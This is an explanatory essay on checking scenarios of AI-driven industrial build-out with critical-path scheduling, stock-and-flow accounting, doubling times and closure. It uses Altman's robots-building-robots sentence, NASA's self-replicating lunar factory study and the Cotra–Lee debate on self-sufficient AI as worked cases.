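# Checking Build-out Chains in Scenarios: Critical Paths, Stocks and Flows, and Doubling Times

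## What a build-out chain is and the two questions to ask of one

A build-out chain is a set of production steps, called links, some of which supply what is needed to build or run the others. For example, a copper mine feeds a refinery, the refinery feeds a motor factory, and the motor factory feeds a plant that assembles robots. Industrial economies are full of such chains. As long as people staff every link, a chain can grow only about as fast as its owners can find and train workers. In some forecasts of advanced AI, people no longer have to staff every link because the robots made at the end of the chain do the work at the beginning, and output grows at rates no large economy has ever reached. Whether a chain could really grow that fast is partly a matter of opinion about AI, but much of it is arithmetic. Engineers and economists worked out most of the methods between the 1930s and the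 1960s.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described such a chain in one sentence of his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. People would make "the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way", and those robots would then operate the whole supply chain by digging and refining minerals, driving trucks and running factories. They would build more robots, which would build chip factories and data centres. Altman wrote that the rate of progress "will obviously be quite different" in that case. The sentence is conditional, and it gives no date for the millionth robot and no figure for how fast the rest would follow. Altman comes closest to giving a date when he writes that robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off" and that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

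The links in Altman's chain depend on each other in two ways. Copper stays in the robot it goes into, so every new robot needs new copper. A robot that works in a copper mine can work there again the next day, so the mine needs a certain number of robots on hand and only has to replace the ones that wear out. The chain also has no natural first link, since the mine needs robots and the robots need copper from the mine. The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, described this kind of production as circular, meaning that one good helps to make a second, which helps to make the first. Production can't start if every link is waiting for another, so Altman's chain begins with a million robots built the old-fashioned way.

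A self-expanding system's closure is the share of its own inputs that it can make for itself. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* records a debate about what Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots so that they need no mental or physical work from people. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen. Altman's "entire supply chain" seems to mean much the same as self-sufficient AI, but a real chain could well stop short of that. If it made its own steel and motors but bought its chips, its speed would depend partly on how many chips somebody else could sell.

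### Stocks, flows, lead times and growth rates

A million robots is a stock, a quantity that exists at a moment. Robots made per year are a flow, a quantity per unit of time. Jay Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, used a bathtub to explain the difference: the water in the tub is a stock, and the flow of water changes it. A company's accounts keep the two on separate pages, with stocks on the balance sheet and flows in the profit-and-loss statement. For robots the connection is

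robots in service next year = robots in service now + robots made − robots scrapped.

Scenarios often give one of these quantities where the argument needs the other, and the gap between them can be large. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, a flow of about 64,000 a year. At that constant rate, makers would need more than fifteen years to ship Altman's million. They would still not have a million in service, because robots wear out. If each one lasts five years (an assumption, since hardly any humanoid has yet been at work that long), that flow can sustain at most 320,000 robots.

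But the flow is growing. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports Counterpoint's count of more than 22,000 robots for the first half of the year, up close to 300 percent, or nearly fourfold, on the year before. If the flow keeps quadrupling every year from its autumn level, the millionth robot will ship in a little over two years. If it only doubles every year, that will take about three and a half. Trackers disagree about the starting point. For the same six months, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. But under yearly doubling, a starting flow 50 percent higher brings the millionth robot forward by only about six months. The growth rate matters far more, and it is less certain, since nobody knows how long a young industry can keep quadrupling. These counts also include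 machines regardless of what they can do, while Altman's million have to be able to run a mine.

Lead time is the time from the decision to build or order something until it works. It consists of queue time, while the supplier fills earlier orders, and build time, while the thing is made, installed and brought into service. Suppose a robot maker orders a large press and gets it running fourteen months later, after nine months in the queue and five of manufacture and installation. Overtime at the press maker might take a few weeks off the five months, but the nine-month wait will shrink little unless the press maker expands or another customer gives up its place. In a boom, the queue is the part that grows. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects investors in an automated economy to outbid everyone else for machinery, and notes that the machine tools for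 building robots are already scarce.

Capacity is in the pipeline when work on it has started but it is not yet producing. A robot factory with a planned output of 100,000 a year and a lead time of two years produces no robots for those two years. If a scenario includes that output from the day of the announcement, every later step happens two years too early.

The growth rate, g, is the continuous rate of exponential growth per year. A quantity that grows at rate g is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years. It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which happens when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. So

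doubling time = 0.693 / g.

A growth rate of 0.69 a year doubles output in one year, and a rate of 0.35 doubles it in two. Over a decade, the first multiplies output by about a thousand and the second by about 32, so it matters which rate a scenario uses.

A continuous growth rate g is lower than the percentage increase over a year, and the gap widens as growth gets faster. At g = 0.35, output is about 42 percent higher after twelve months, and at g = 0.69 it is 100 percent higher. Reading 0.69 as "69 percent a year" gives a doubling time of sixteen months instead of the correct twelve. At the two or three percent a year of ordinary economies, the error is very small.

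### When does output start, and how fast does it grow?

Altman's sentence turns on the words "but then". Ahead of them stand a million robots that people have to make, and what one wants to know is when. After them the robots make robots, and what one wants to know is how fast. So there are two questions to put to any build-out chain:

- When can the first output arrive?
- How fast can output grow after that?

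The date of the first output depends on which steps must follow one another. A refinery cannot run before there is ore, and a robot factory cannot run before its machine tools are in place. Other steps can happen at the same time. The critical path is the sequence of dependent steps with the longest total lead time, and that total sets the earliest possible date. Neither a large economy nearby nor a high growth rate later on shortens it.

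Growth after that date depends on stocks, flows and feedback: how much new capacity the existing capacity can produce in a year, how much of the output goes back into the chain instead of to customers, and how soon new capacity starts to work. A two-year lead time on the critical path delays the first output once, by two years, but the same lead time on every new factory slows each round of expansion for as long as the chain keeps growing.

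A chain can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a scenario written in January 2027 has the first robots leaving a new factory by the end of 2028 and output growing eightfold by the end of 2031, which means doubling every year. If every input is at hand and the factory takes eighteen months to build and three more months to bring into service, the first robots appear around the end of September 2028, in time for the scenario's opening date. But if the factory and its suppliers can make only enough machinery in a year to enlarge their own capacity by about a fifth, then g is about 0.2, the doubling time is three and a half years, and output rises only 1.8 times by the end of 2031. Now suppose instead that the chain's capacity can double every year, but the factory depends on metal from a mine that takes six years to open. The growth rate is then fast enough, but the first robot doesn't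 arrive until 2033, so there is no output at the end of 2031.

Binder's own results show a similar split across a whole economy. From US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy, once running, could double its physical output roughly every year. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy in less detail, with 71 sectors instead of 402 industries. In that model, total production takes several years to double even once, because the economy starts with few autonomous robots and few of the tools for making them. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Doubling every year from the start would instead have multiplied it by sixteen in those first four years. The model starts on the day AI can do the cognitive work that people do, so the time until that day has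 to be added to these figures.

Binder keeps the two results separate. They are easy to confuse when retelling them, because a doubling time sounds like a forecast but doesn't include any dates.

### Where the tools come from

Critical-path scheduling began at the chemical company DuPont, which wanted a better way to plan and schedule the design and construction of its plants. *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) dates the work from December 1956 to February 1959. James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, and Morgan Walker, an engineer at DuPont, presented the method to a computer conference in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959).

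The US Navy independently developed a closely related method. Its purpose was to plan, evaluate and control the programme that built the Polaris submarine-launched missile, according to the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958). The Navy's work on the method began on 27 January 1958 and became known by its initials, PERT. The Navy team introduced the term "critical path" for what Kelley and Walker had been calling the "main chain".

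Stock-flow modelling started with a puzzle at General Electric. Forrester, in *The beginning of system dynamics*, recalls managers who could not understand why their household appliance plants worked three or four shifts in some years and laid off half the staff a few years later. Forrester had moved from engineering to MIT's new management school in 1956. Forrester used a pencil and a notebook page to track inventories, employees and orders from week to week under the company's hiring and stocking rules, and found that employment could rise and fall even if orders never changed. The book *Industrial Dynamics* followed in 1961. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, treats it as the founding work of the field now called system dynamics.

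Input-output analysis is older. In 1931 the economist Wassily Leontief set out to build a theory of how all the markets in an economy fit together, one that could be filled in with real data. His autobiographical note, *Wassily Leontief*, mentions a 1932 grant for the first input-output tables of the American economy, covering 1919 and 1929. The resulting book appeared in 1941. Von Neumann's purpose was more abstract. His paper, which he first read at Princeton in the winter of 1932, is about an economy whose goods are used to make one another. He wanted to know which production processes such an economy would use, what prices and interest rate would go with them, and how fast the whole economy could grow. Its maximum growth rate is the fastest steady pace the available methods allow when the economy reinvests everything beyond the necessities of life. The paper came out in German in the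 late 1930s and in English in 1945.

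## Turning a scenario into a map of what depends on what

To schedule a build-out chain, or to work out how fast it might grow, one first has to know which steps need which others. Scenarios are mostly stories and leave much of this out, so the reader has to reconstruct it. The work goes in this order:

1. List every physical claim, with its quantity, unit and date.
2. Mark each one as a stock or a flow.
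3. Ask what each item needs in order to exist or to run.
4. Draw an arrow to the item from each thing it needs.
5. Add the inputs that the text leaves out, and ask what those need in turn.

The first two steps take only a few minutes, and they can show that a scenario is too vague to check. In Altman's sentence about robots that build robots, the only number is the stock of a million. Mining, refining and trucking are flows, but the sentence gives no tonnes per year for any of them. "More robots" could mean a million more in service or a million more every year. It's best to leave such gaps unfilled for as long as possible. Anyone who fills one with a guess should label it, because otherwise the check tests the guess instead of the scenario.

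### What an arrow can mean

One thing can depend on another in three ways: production uses up a material, production needs equipment that is already in place, or some event has to come first.

The need for a material, such as copper or electricity, rises and falls with output:

tonnes needed per year = tonnes per robot × robots made per year.

For equipment, the need is for a number of machines on hand:

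machines needed = output per year ÷ output per machine per year.

An event, such as the granting of a permit, has no quantity. The next step can't start until the event has happened.

In an example with invented figures, a factory is designed to make 100,000 robots a year. Each robot contains 20 kilograms of copper and 30 precision gears, and one grinding machine finishes 10,000 gears a year. The factory needs 2,000 tonnes of copper every year, 300 grinding machines at the start plus replacements as they wear out, and a building permit. Doubling the planned output raises copper use to 4,000 tonnes a year and requires 300 more grinding machines, but the permit may take no longer than before.

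Mixing these up causes errors of different sizes. Someone who treats grinders as a material will conclude that the factory needs 300 new ones each year, while treating copper as equipment means budgeting for 2,000 tonnes and running out after twelve months. Forgetting the permit is the easiest mistake to miss because it changes only the date, not the quantities. Some inputs need more than one arrow. For example, a factory uses up electricity, but it also depends on power stations that must already exist and on the grid company making the connection before any electricity can arrive.

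### Finding what the text leaves out

Engineers designing a factory for a place with no shops must account for every input. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself, and NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) includes their checklist. The group asked whether the system could assemble all the machines it consists of, make their subassemblies and parts, extract the materials, and mine the minerals. They also asked whether it could transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything. For each task, they wanted to know whether the system could do it for every item, in large enough quantities, and fast enough.

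Altman's sentence covers much of the first half of this list by mentioning digging, refining, trucks and factories. It leaves out inspection, storage, repair and power. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on what a self-replicating economy would need, adds silicon refining, machine tools, dies, and roads and bridges.

Altman has since filled one of the gaps. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports a podcast interview from October in which he described robots that run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and build data centres. The interviewer, John Collison, asked whether permits and parts were holding up data centres more than labour was. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts, and that this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time". That is a reasonable answer about parts, but it doesn't address permits, because a permit is an event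 that more robots do not speed up.

The table below shows the 2025 sentence after all five steps. The last three columns give only examples of needs, and the lists could be much longer.

| Link | In Altman's sentence? | Stock or flow | Uses up | Equipment it needs | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First robots | One million, no date | Stock | Metals, magnets, chips, batteries | Existing factories and their workers | Someone designs a robot that can do the work |
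| Mining | Yes, no figure | Flow (tonnes a year) | Fuel or power, explosives | Diggers, crushers, robots | Survey and permit |
| Refining | Yes, no figure | Flow (tonnes a year) | Ore, power, chemicals | Smelters, separation plants | A mine delivers ore |
| Trucking | Yes, no figure | Flow (loads a year) | Fuel or power, tyres | Trucks, roads | Approval for driverless trucks |
| Later robots | "More" | Unclear | Same as the first robots | Robot factories | The factory passes its test runs |
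| Chip factories | Yes, no figure | Stock | Wafers, gases, power | Lithography machines, clean rooms | Engineers tune the process |
| Data centres | Yes, no figure | Stock | Power | Chips, cooling plant | Grid connection |
| Power | No | Flow (kilowatt-hours a year) | Fuel, in some plants | Power stations, lines | Permit and grid connection |
| Machine tools | No | Stock | Castings, bearings, electronics | Other machine tools | The order reaches the front of the queue |
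| Precision gears | No | Flow (gears a year) | Hardened steel | Gear-grinding machines | The robot maker tests and accepts them |
| Repair | No | Flow (repairs a year) | Spare parts | Workshops, robots able to repair | The spare part reaches the site |

"Refining" in the sentence covers several industries, including copper smelting, silicon purification and the separation of rare earths for magnets. These use different plants, so a full map would give each its own row. Gears should also have their own row because a shortage of them can hold up a robot that has every other part. A scenario that gives numbers for its robots, as *AI 2027* does, would leave fewer blanks in the second column.

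### How far upstream to go

Every item added to the table requires other items, so the list could keep growing. NASA's group gave a condition for it to end. Suppose the list starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, m further kinds that aren't yet listed. The list then grows to 1,000 × (1 + m + m² + …), which equals 1,000 / (1 − m) if m is less than one. It stops at 2,000 kinds if m is 0.5 and at 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is one or more, it never stops. For the economy as a whole, the list must end, because the world's machines together make all the world's machines.

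People disagree about how small a part of the economy could manage this alone. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that automated mines, machine-tool makers and motor factories could form a nearly self-contained group and grow without waiting for the rest of the economy. A commenter answered that almost everything is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a fully self-contained group would have to be as large as a big country's economy. A reply in the same thread accepts that the group would be very big, but notes that much of today's manufacturing makes consumer goods, which robots don't need.

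The commenter is probably right about how interconnected the economy is, but shared inputs also make the map easier to finish. Once steel has a row, each additional item that needs steel adds an arrow but no new row. The commenter's point does mean that staples such as steel belong on the map, however ordinary they seem.

In practice, the map can stop at any input the chain could buy in the amounts the scenario calls for without much effect on the market. A million robots with 20 kilograms of copper each would contain 20,000 tonnes. The world mines more than 20 million tonnes a year, so the map for the first million can treat copper as bought. A billion robots would take about a year of the world's output, so their map has to include mines. As the chain grows, the stopping points move upstream, and a map that was good enough for a scenario's first year may not go back far enough for its fifth.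 Going further back is also useful wherever an input has very few makers, as lithography machines do, or a long lead time.

### Unrolling a loop into rounds

Once the arrows are drawn, the mutual dependence of robots and mines appears as a loop, which can't be scheduled. Suppose robots take two years to open a mine, and a factory takes another year to turn the mine's copper into robots. If the mine opens in year M, the robots are ready in year M + 1 and open the mine in year M + 3, so M would have to equal M + 3, which is impossible.

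The robots that build a mine are different from the robots made from its copper, so giving each batch its own number removes the loop from the map. The chain then starts with Altman's first million robots, and every arrow runs forward in time. The second mine opens three years after the first, and the third three years after that.

| Round | Who does the work | What it adds | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
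| 0 | People, in existing mines and factories | The first million robots | A capable design, enough parts |
| 1 | The first million robots | New mines, refineries, power stations and robot factories | Permits, and machine tools from existing makers |
| 2 | The new mines and factories, run by robots | The second batch of robots | Ore, power, test runs |
| 3 | Both batches of robots | More mines and factories, then chip plants and data centres | Lithography machines, grid connections |

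The chain makes clear, as the sentence does not, that the robots start to increase their own supply only when round 1 adds capacity. If they only took over jobs in existing mines, they would free the miners for other work but would produce no extra copper unless the mines had been short of workers. Adding capacity takes permits and machine tools as well as labour.

Real rounds also overlap, because links have different lead times. A robot factory that takes two years to build will be running long before a mine that takes six, and until the mine opens, the factory has to use copper from older mines. In such a chain, numbering batches by calendar year works better than numbering them by round. The 2033 batch of robots then depends on mines started in 2027 or earlier.

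### Closure and the factory on the Moon

The NASA study unrolled its loop into a year-by-year table of growth. A 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon, takes a year to unpack, and then makes 100 tons of its own components every year. The machinery amounts to two seeds after two years, 16 after five and 512 after ten. These are working years, and the table counts each as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon spends half its time in the dark. Treating the one-year replication time as a calendar year would therefore make the factory replicate twice as fast as the study assumed.

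The group chose a one-year copying time and a 100-ton seed as trial values, rather than deriving them, and then estimated what machinery that would take. Their estimates for the parts of the seed added up to between 63 and 146 tons. They called these numbers crude but took them as a tentative sign that the idea was feasible. The study is better evidence about closure, the share of inputs made on site, than about copying time.

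Earlier studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent. The rest, called "vitamin parts", would be light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those figures came from factories that make other products rather than copies of themselves. In one such design, hosted on the National Space Society's website, the factory makes about 100,000 tons of components a year for solar power satellites, and the finished satellites are roughly 90 percent lunar material. That percentage does not establish whether the factory could replace its own machines. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) makes the same distinction, since recycling or producing bulk materials does not show that a plant can renew the machinery that does the work.

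The last few percent of closure also require the most soil. The NASA group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to get the chemical elements it needs. For 90 percent closure, it would need between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. For 100 percent, a factory designed to use only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms, and one using the 84 elements in the group's estimate for American industry would need nearly 3,000. The group concluded that importing the last 5 or 10 percent might well be cheaper.

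Importing 5 percent sounds like a small dependence, and for one copy it is. At 95 percent closure, each new 100-ton unit needs 5 tons from Earth. But the number of new units doubles every working year, and so do the imports:

| Working year | New units | Imports (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 7 | 32 | 160 |
| 10 | 256 | 1,280 |
| 15 | 8,192 | 40,960 |

By year 7 the vitamins for one year outweigh the original seed. NASA's group reckoned 100 tons as very roughly what four Apollo missions could carry to the Moon, so year 10 would take about fifty such missions and year 15 more than 1,600. If the rockets can't deliver that, the factory cannot use its capacity. The limit is

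new capacity per year = outside supply per year / (1 − closure).

At 95 percent closure, a factory can add twenty tons of machinery for every ton it receives from outside. If deliveries stay at 200 tons a year, it can add at most 4,000 tons a year however large it becomes, so its exponential growth ends. If deliveries grow by 10 percent a year, the factory will eventually grow at the same rate. Raising closure to 99 percent lets it add a hundred tons for every ton delivered, but a factory that doubles every year outgrows that fivefold gain in a little over two years.

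In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) ran into the same problem when modelling a lunar industry. Within a few decades of exponential growth, even the tiny computer chips become too expensive to launch. They solve this by raising closure from one generation of machines to the next. The first generation arrives complete from Earth and builds a second that is cruder and imports only its electronics boxes. A later generation makes its own circuit boards and imports only the chips, and the one after that builds the lithography machines for making chips on the Moon. In their rough modelling, this takes about 20 years and as little as 12 tons of cargo. They left out the cost of developing the technology.

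A closure figure also depends on what counts as an input. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) describes making replication practical "by reclassifying inputs", with computers and lasers sent from Earth. NASA's group gave the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Mass is also a poor measure of closure, since a robot without its chips may be 99 percent complete by mass and still be unable to move. For Altman's chain, a more useful question is which inputs would have to come from outside and how fast their makers could expand.

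### Could a chain do without people?

Human labour is also an input, and chains can depend on it to different degrees. The limiting case is what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, which needs no human labour. Cotra's test, given in a blog post, is whether the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would also have to keep every mine, chip plant and power station in repair.

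In Asterisk's debate, Cotra calls the arrival of such a system "more likely than not within 10 years". Timothy B. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives the system less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 percent chance of never arriving.

Much of Lee's case rests on repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot isn't worth having if it goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Six years ago, he thought Starship's sidewalk delivery robots were about to spread everywhere. They still haven't, and he can't say exactly why. Cotra thinks robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, and AI is improving quickly. On a map, the argument is about the size of one flow, the number of robots replaced each year. If robots last five years, a fleet of a million needs 200,000 replacements a year. If they last one year, it needs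 a million, so a factory that makes a million robots a year can only keep the fleet at its current size.

Lee also argues that the work is scattered. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, or up a telephone pole, or in a crawl space joining fibres, to do the 1 percent of a job that the robot can't. He thinks a society run by AI would still need tens of millions of people for this. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough, because she expects general-purpose robots to take over these odd tasks at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing.

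A build-out can also depend on tacit knowledge, which workers have but manuals don't record. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on those jobs, because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee doubts the first point because he isn't sure that labour is what limits a chip plant.

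They also differ on how long the build-out would take once the technology works. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. In the blog post, Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks or regulation would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Lee's figure is not especially pessimistic. If production starts at the 64,000 humanoids a year of autumn 2026 and doubles every year, the total passes 100 million in about ten years and a billion in about thirteen, even if none wear out. Cotra could be right only if production grew faster than that, if it began growing before the AI was ready, or if the AI needed far fewer robots. Cotra also allows that tiny self-replicating machines, closer to biology, could make humanoids unnecessary, which would require a different map.

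The speed of a chain like Altman's depends much less on who wins this debate than one might think. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire people for the rest, and scale up the whole system. By the closure formula, a chain in which people do 1 percent of the work can grow a hundredfold with the same number of workers, provided they have the right skills and live in the right places. A fully self-sufficient chain can also be slow. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes "adequacy", when machines can just barely keep a sector going by themselves, from "parity", when losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing the people.

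Cotra would like someone to map the whole production stack behind AI, count the people it requires, and track that number as it falls. She guesses it is tens of millions today.

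## Working out the earliest date for the first output

Once every arrow on the map runs forward in time and every step has a duration, you can find the earliest date of the first output by addition, using the method that Kelley and Walker presented in 1959. Large projects use software for this, but most chains in scenarios are short enough to work out on paper.

In this invented example, a company starts work on a mine, a refinery, a parts factory and an assembly plant on the same day, at month 0. The mine takes 36 months, the refinery 24, the parts factory 12 and the assembly plant 9. The first usable metal comes 3 months after the mine and refinery are both ready. The first parts come 2 months after the metal and the parts factory are both ready, and the first robots come 1 month after the parts and the assembly plant are both ready.

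### Forwards for the date, backwards for the slack

The forward pass begins at month 0 and goes through the steps in order. A step can start when the last of the things it needs is ready:

earliest start = the latest of the earliest finishes among the steps it waits for

earliest finish = earliest start + duration.

The refinery is ready in month 24, but the mine isn't ready until month 36, so the first metal comes in month 39. The parts factory, ready since month 12, produces its first parts in month 41, and the assembly plant, ready since month 9, produces the first robots in month 42. A company that starts on 1 January 2027 therefore has its first robots at the end of June 2030.

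Adding all seven durations gives 87 months, which is right only if no two steps can overlap. The longest step, the mine, takes 36 months, but using that figure alone leaves out everything that has to follow the mine.

The backward pass starts from month 42 and works out how late each step could finish without moving that date:

latest finish = the earliest of the latest starts among the steps that wait for it

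latest start = latest finish − duration

slack = latest finish − earliest finish.

Making the first robots takes one month, so the parts and the assembly plant must be ready by month 41. Making the first parts takes two months, so the metal and the parts factory must be ready by month 39, and so on back to the start.

| Step | Months | Waits for | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Slack |
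|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 36 | – | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Refinery | 24 | – | 0 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| First metal | 3 | Mine, refinery | 36 | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Parts factory | 12 | – | 0 | 12 | 39 | 27 |
| First parts | 2 | First metal, parts factory | 39 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| Assembly plant | 9 | – | 0 | 9 | 41 | 32 |
| First robots | 1 | First parts, assembly plant | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The steps without slack form the critical path, which runs from the mine through the first metal and the first parts to the first robots. A month's delay in any of them delays the robots by a month. The assembly plant could finish 32 months late without delaying the robots, so the company has no reason to start building it on the first day and then maintain it while it stands empty.

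Slack shows which durations are worth researching. The assembly plant could take four times as long as assumed and the first output would still take 42 months, but a 10 percent error in the mine's duration would shift that date by almost four months.

### What a faster mine is worth

Suppose the company halves the mine's build time, from 36 months to 18. The first metal now comes in month 27 and the first robots in month 30, only 12 months sooner than before, because the refinery still takes 24 months. The refinery has become critical, and the mine has 6 months of slack. Speeding up the mine alone could save at most 12 months, which was the refinery's original slack.

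The company could also avoid the wait by buying metal from existing mines and refineries. The parts factory is then the slowest step the robots depend on. It opens in month 12, the first parts follow in month 14 and the first robots in month 15. This takes 27 months off the schedule, more than twice the saving from the faster mine, and requires no new mining technology. It also cuts the assembly plant's slack from 32 months to 5, so the plant's duration, which hardly mattered before, now needs a closer look.

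The mine matters again once the existing supply runs out. Its metal still arrives in month 39, so the diverted metal has to last 27 months from month 12. If the company has bought a nine-month stockpile, the parts factory runs out in month 21 and stands idle for 18 months. If it has instead contracted for a share of other mines' yearly output, the supply does not run out, but it limits how many robots the company can make until the new mine opens.

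A robot maker needs no new mine for its first robots, because even the copper for Altman's first million is a tiny share of what the world already mines. Many new mines do take well over a decade, which is a common objection to fast scenarios. That objection is much stronger against later robots, when the chain needs more material than it can divert from other uses.

### What a duration is made of

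The durations above were invented. For a real chain, somebody has to look them up, and a published figure of "24 months" can include four kinds of time that respond to quite different remedies:

- queue time, which depends on the supplier's other customers;
- time spent waiting for permits, which only a government or a court can shorten;
- work that goes faster with more labour, such as digging, welding and installing machines;
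- physical minimums, such as the weeks that concrete needs to harden.

Permits can take up most of the total lead time. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Securing clean energy technology supply chains* (2022) that the 800-kilometre Cortez pipeline in the United States took eight years to complete, including two years of construction. A scenario with unlimited labour but unchanged laws could have saved at most those two years.

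Scenarios with robots tend to shorten the whole figure, when they should shorten only the labour:

new lead time = time that labour cannot shorten + labour time / speed-up.

Suppose a factory takes 24 months, with 6 months for permits, 14 months of work by crews, and 4 months of curing and test runs. A crew normally works 40 of the week's 168 hours. Robots working at the same pace without a break could do the crews' 14 months of work in a little over 3, cutting the total to about 13 months. Infinitely fast labour would only cut it to 10. Binder's list of physical minimums includes the time that concrete and furnace linings need to cure, and the months a new chip plant needs to raise its share of working chips to a normal level. Adding workers can't shorten these times, though better methods can shorten some of them.

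Queue time is the most changeable of the four. Large transformers, which data centres and factories need for their grid connections, are a current example. The IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* reports that American buyers of some types now wait around 150 weeks, three times as long as in 2021. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in Power Magazine, found an average wait of 128 weeks for power transformers. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), an interview with the head of Hitachi Energy, the largest maker, gives a figure of up to 40 months. Binder puts the manufacture of a power transformer at about three months, roughly a tenth of the surveyed wait. Most of the rest must be queue time, although makers also must design the largest units individually for each site.

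In the invented chain, whether such a wait delays the robots depends on where the metal comes from. If the assembly plant needs a transformer that arrives after 150 weeks (35 months) and takes another month to install, the plant opens in month 36. If the metal comes from the new mine, the mine is on the critical path, the plant has 5 months of slack, and the robots still come in month 42. With diverted metal, the transformer is on the critical path, and the robots come in month 37 instead of month 15.

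A buyer can shorten its own wait by paying more. The IEA notes that data-centre developers often do so and are getting ahead of other customers. But this pushes other buyers back, so it can speed up a single company's plan but not a scenario where the whole economy is expanding at once. The queue as a whole shortens only if makers produce more. If a maker builds 100 units a year and has 250 orders ahead of a new one, the wait is 30 months. If it doubles its capacity after a year, the wait falls to 21 months. American makers have been slow to expand because earlier booms ended in busts. Several are now expanding, including Siemens Energy, whose first US power transformer factory is due to start production in 2027, but the IEA expects the shortage to take years to clear.

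Binder reasonably leaves order backlogs out when calculating how fast an automated economy could grow steadily, because a backlog shows how many orders are waiting, not how long the product takes to make. A queued order doesn't tie up steel or machine time the way a half-built factory does. In steady growth, a company can also foresee needing a transformer in three years and order it today.

Backlogs count toward the earliest date for the first output. If a breakthrough in robotics surprises everyone, nobody will have placed orders in advance, and suppliers will have sized their plants for the old demand. The full wait for orders then belongs on the critical path, at least until the suppliers' expansions open.

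Durations from a growth model are usually too short for a schedule. In *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), Binder counts only about half of a factory's construction time as the delay, because builders commit materials gradually and the average beam sits unused for only half as long as the first. That is correct for calculating growth, but a schedule must include the whole construction time.

### How long factories take

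In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière of the research group Epoch AI collected factory times for robot production. They assume ordinary human managers and workers but unlimited money. The IEA figures below come from solar and battery plants, which would also supply a robot economy.

| Plant | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New factory in China | 6–9 months at best, usually 10–12 | Denain and Rivière |
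| New factory in most Western countries | Over 2 years | Denain and Rivière |
| Converted car plant in the US | 6–10 months | Denain and Rivière |
| Solar cell or module plant | 4–12 months | IEA |
| Polysilicon plant | 12–40 months | IEA |
| Battery cell plant | Under 1 year (CATL, China) to 4 years (Northvolt, Sweden) | IEA |

Location accounts for much of the spread in factory build times, but it affects the date of the first output only if the factory is near the critical path. If metal is diverted from other uses, an assembly plant that takes 24 months to build instead of 9 delays the first robots from month 15 to month 25. Converting a car plant in 10 months brings the date back to month 15. If the chain has to wait for a new mine, the choice of plant doesn't change the date.

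It also helps to check what period a build time covers. Three of these sources use Tesla's Shanghai factory as an example of fast building. *The AI industrial explosion* gives 168 days, Denain and Rivière give 8 months, and the IEA gives roughly a year. All three are probably correct. The 168 days seem to cover construction alone, Denain and Rivière count from groundbreaking to the first trial cars, and the IEA counts until the factory was complete. None of the three includes finding the site or negotiating with the city. A schedule that allows 168 days for the plant and starts robot production the next day leaves out the time for installing and testing the production line.

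Refineries can be slower than other plants of similar size because their equipment is so specialised. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that companies outside the dominant producing country have very few equipment suppliers to choose from, so they pay more and wait longer. Graphite has only a handful of equipment suppliers, and very pure gallium has just one or two. Once the machines arrive, operators still have to adjust the process until the product is pure enough for a magnet or chip maker to accept. The three months for "first metal" in the invented chain represent this stage, and may well be too short for a new refiner of battery or magnet materials.

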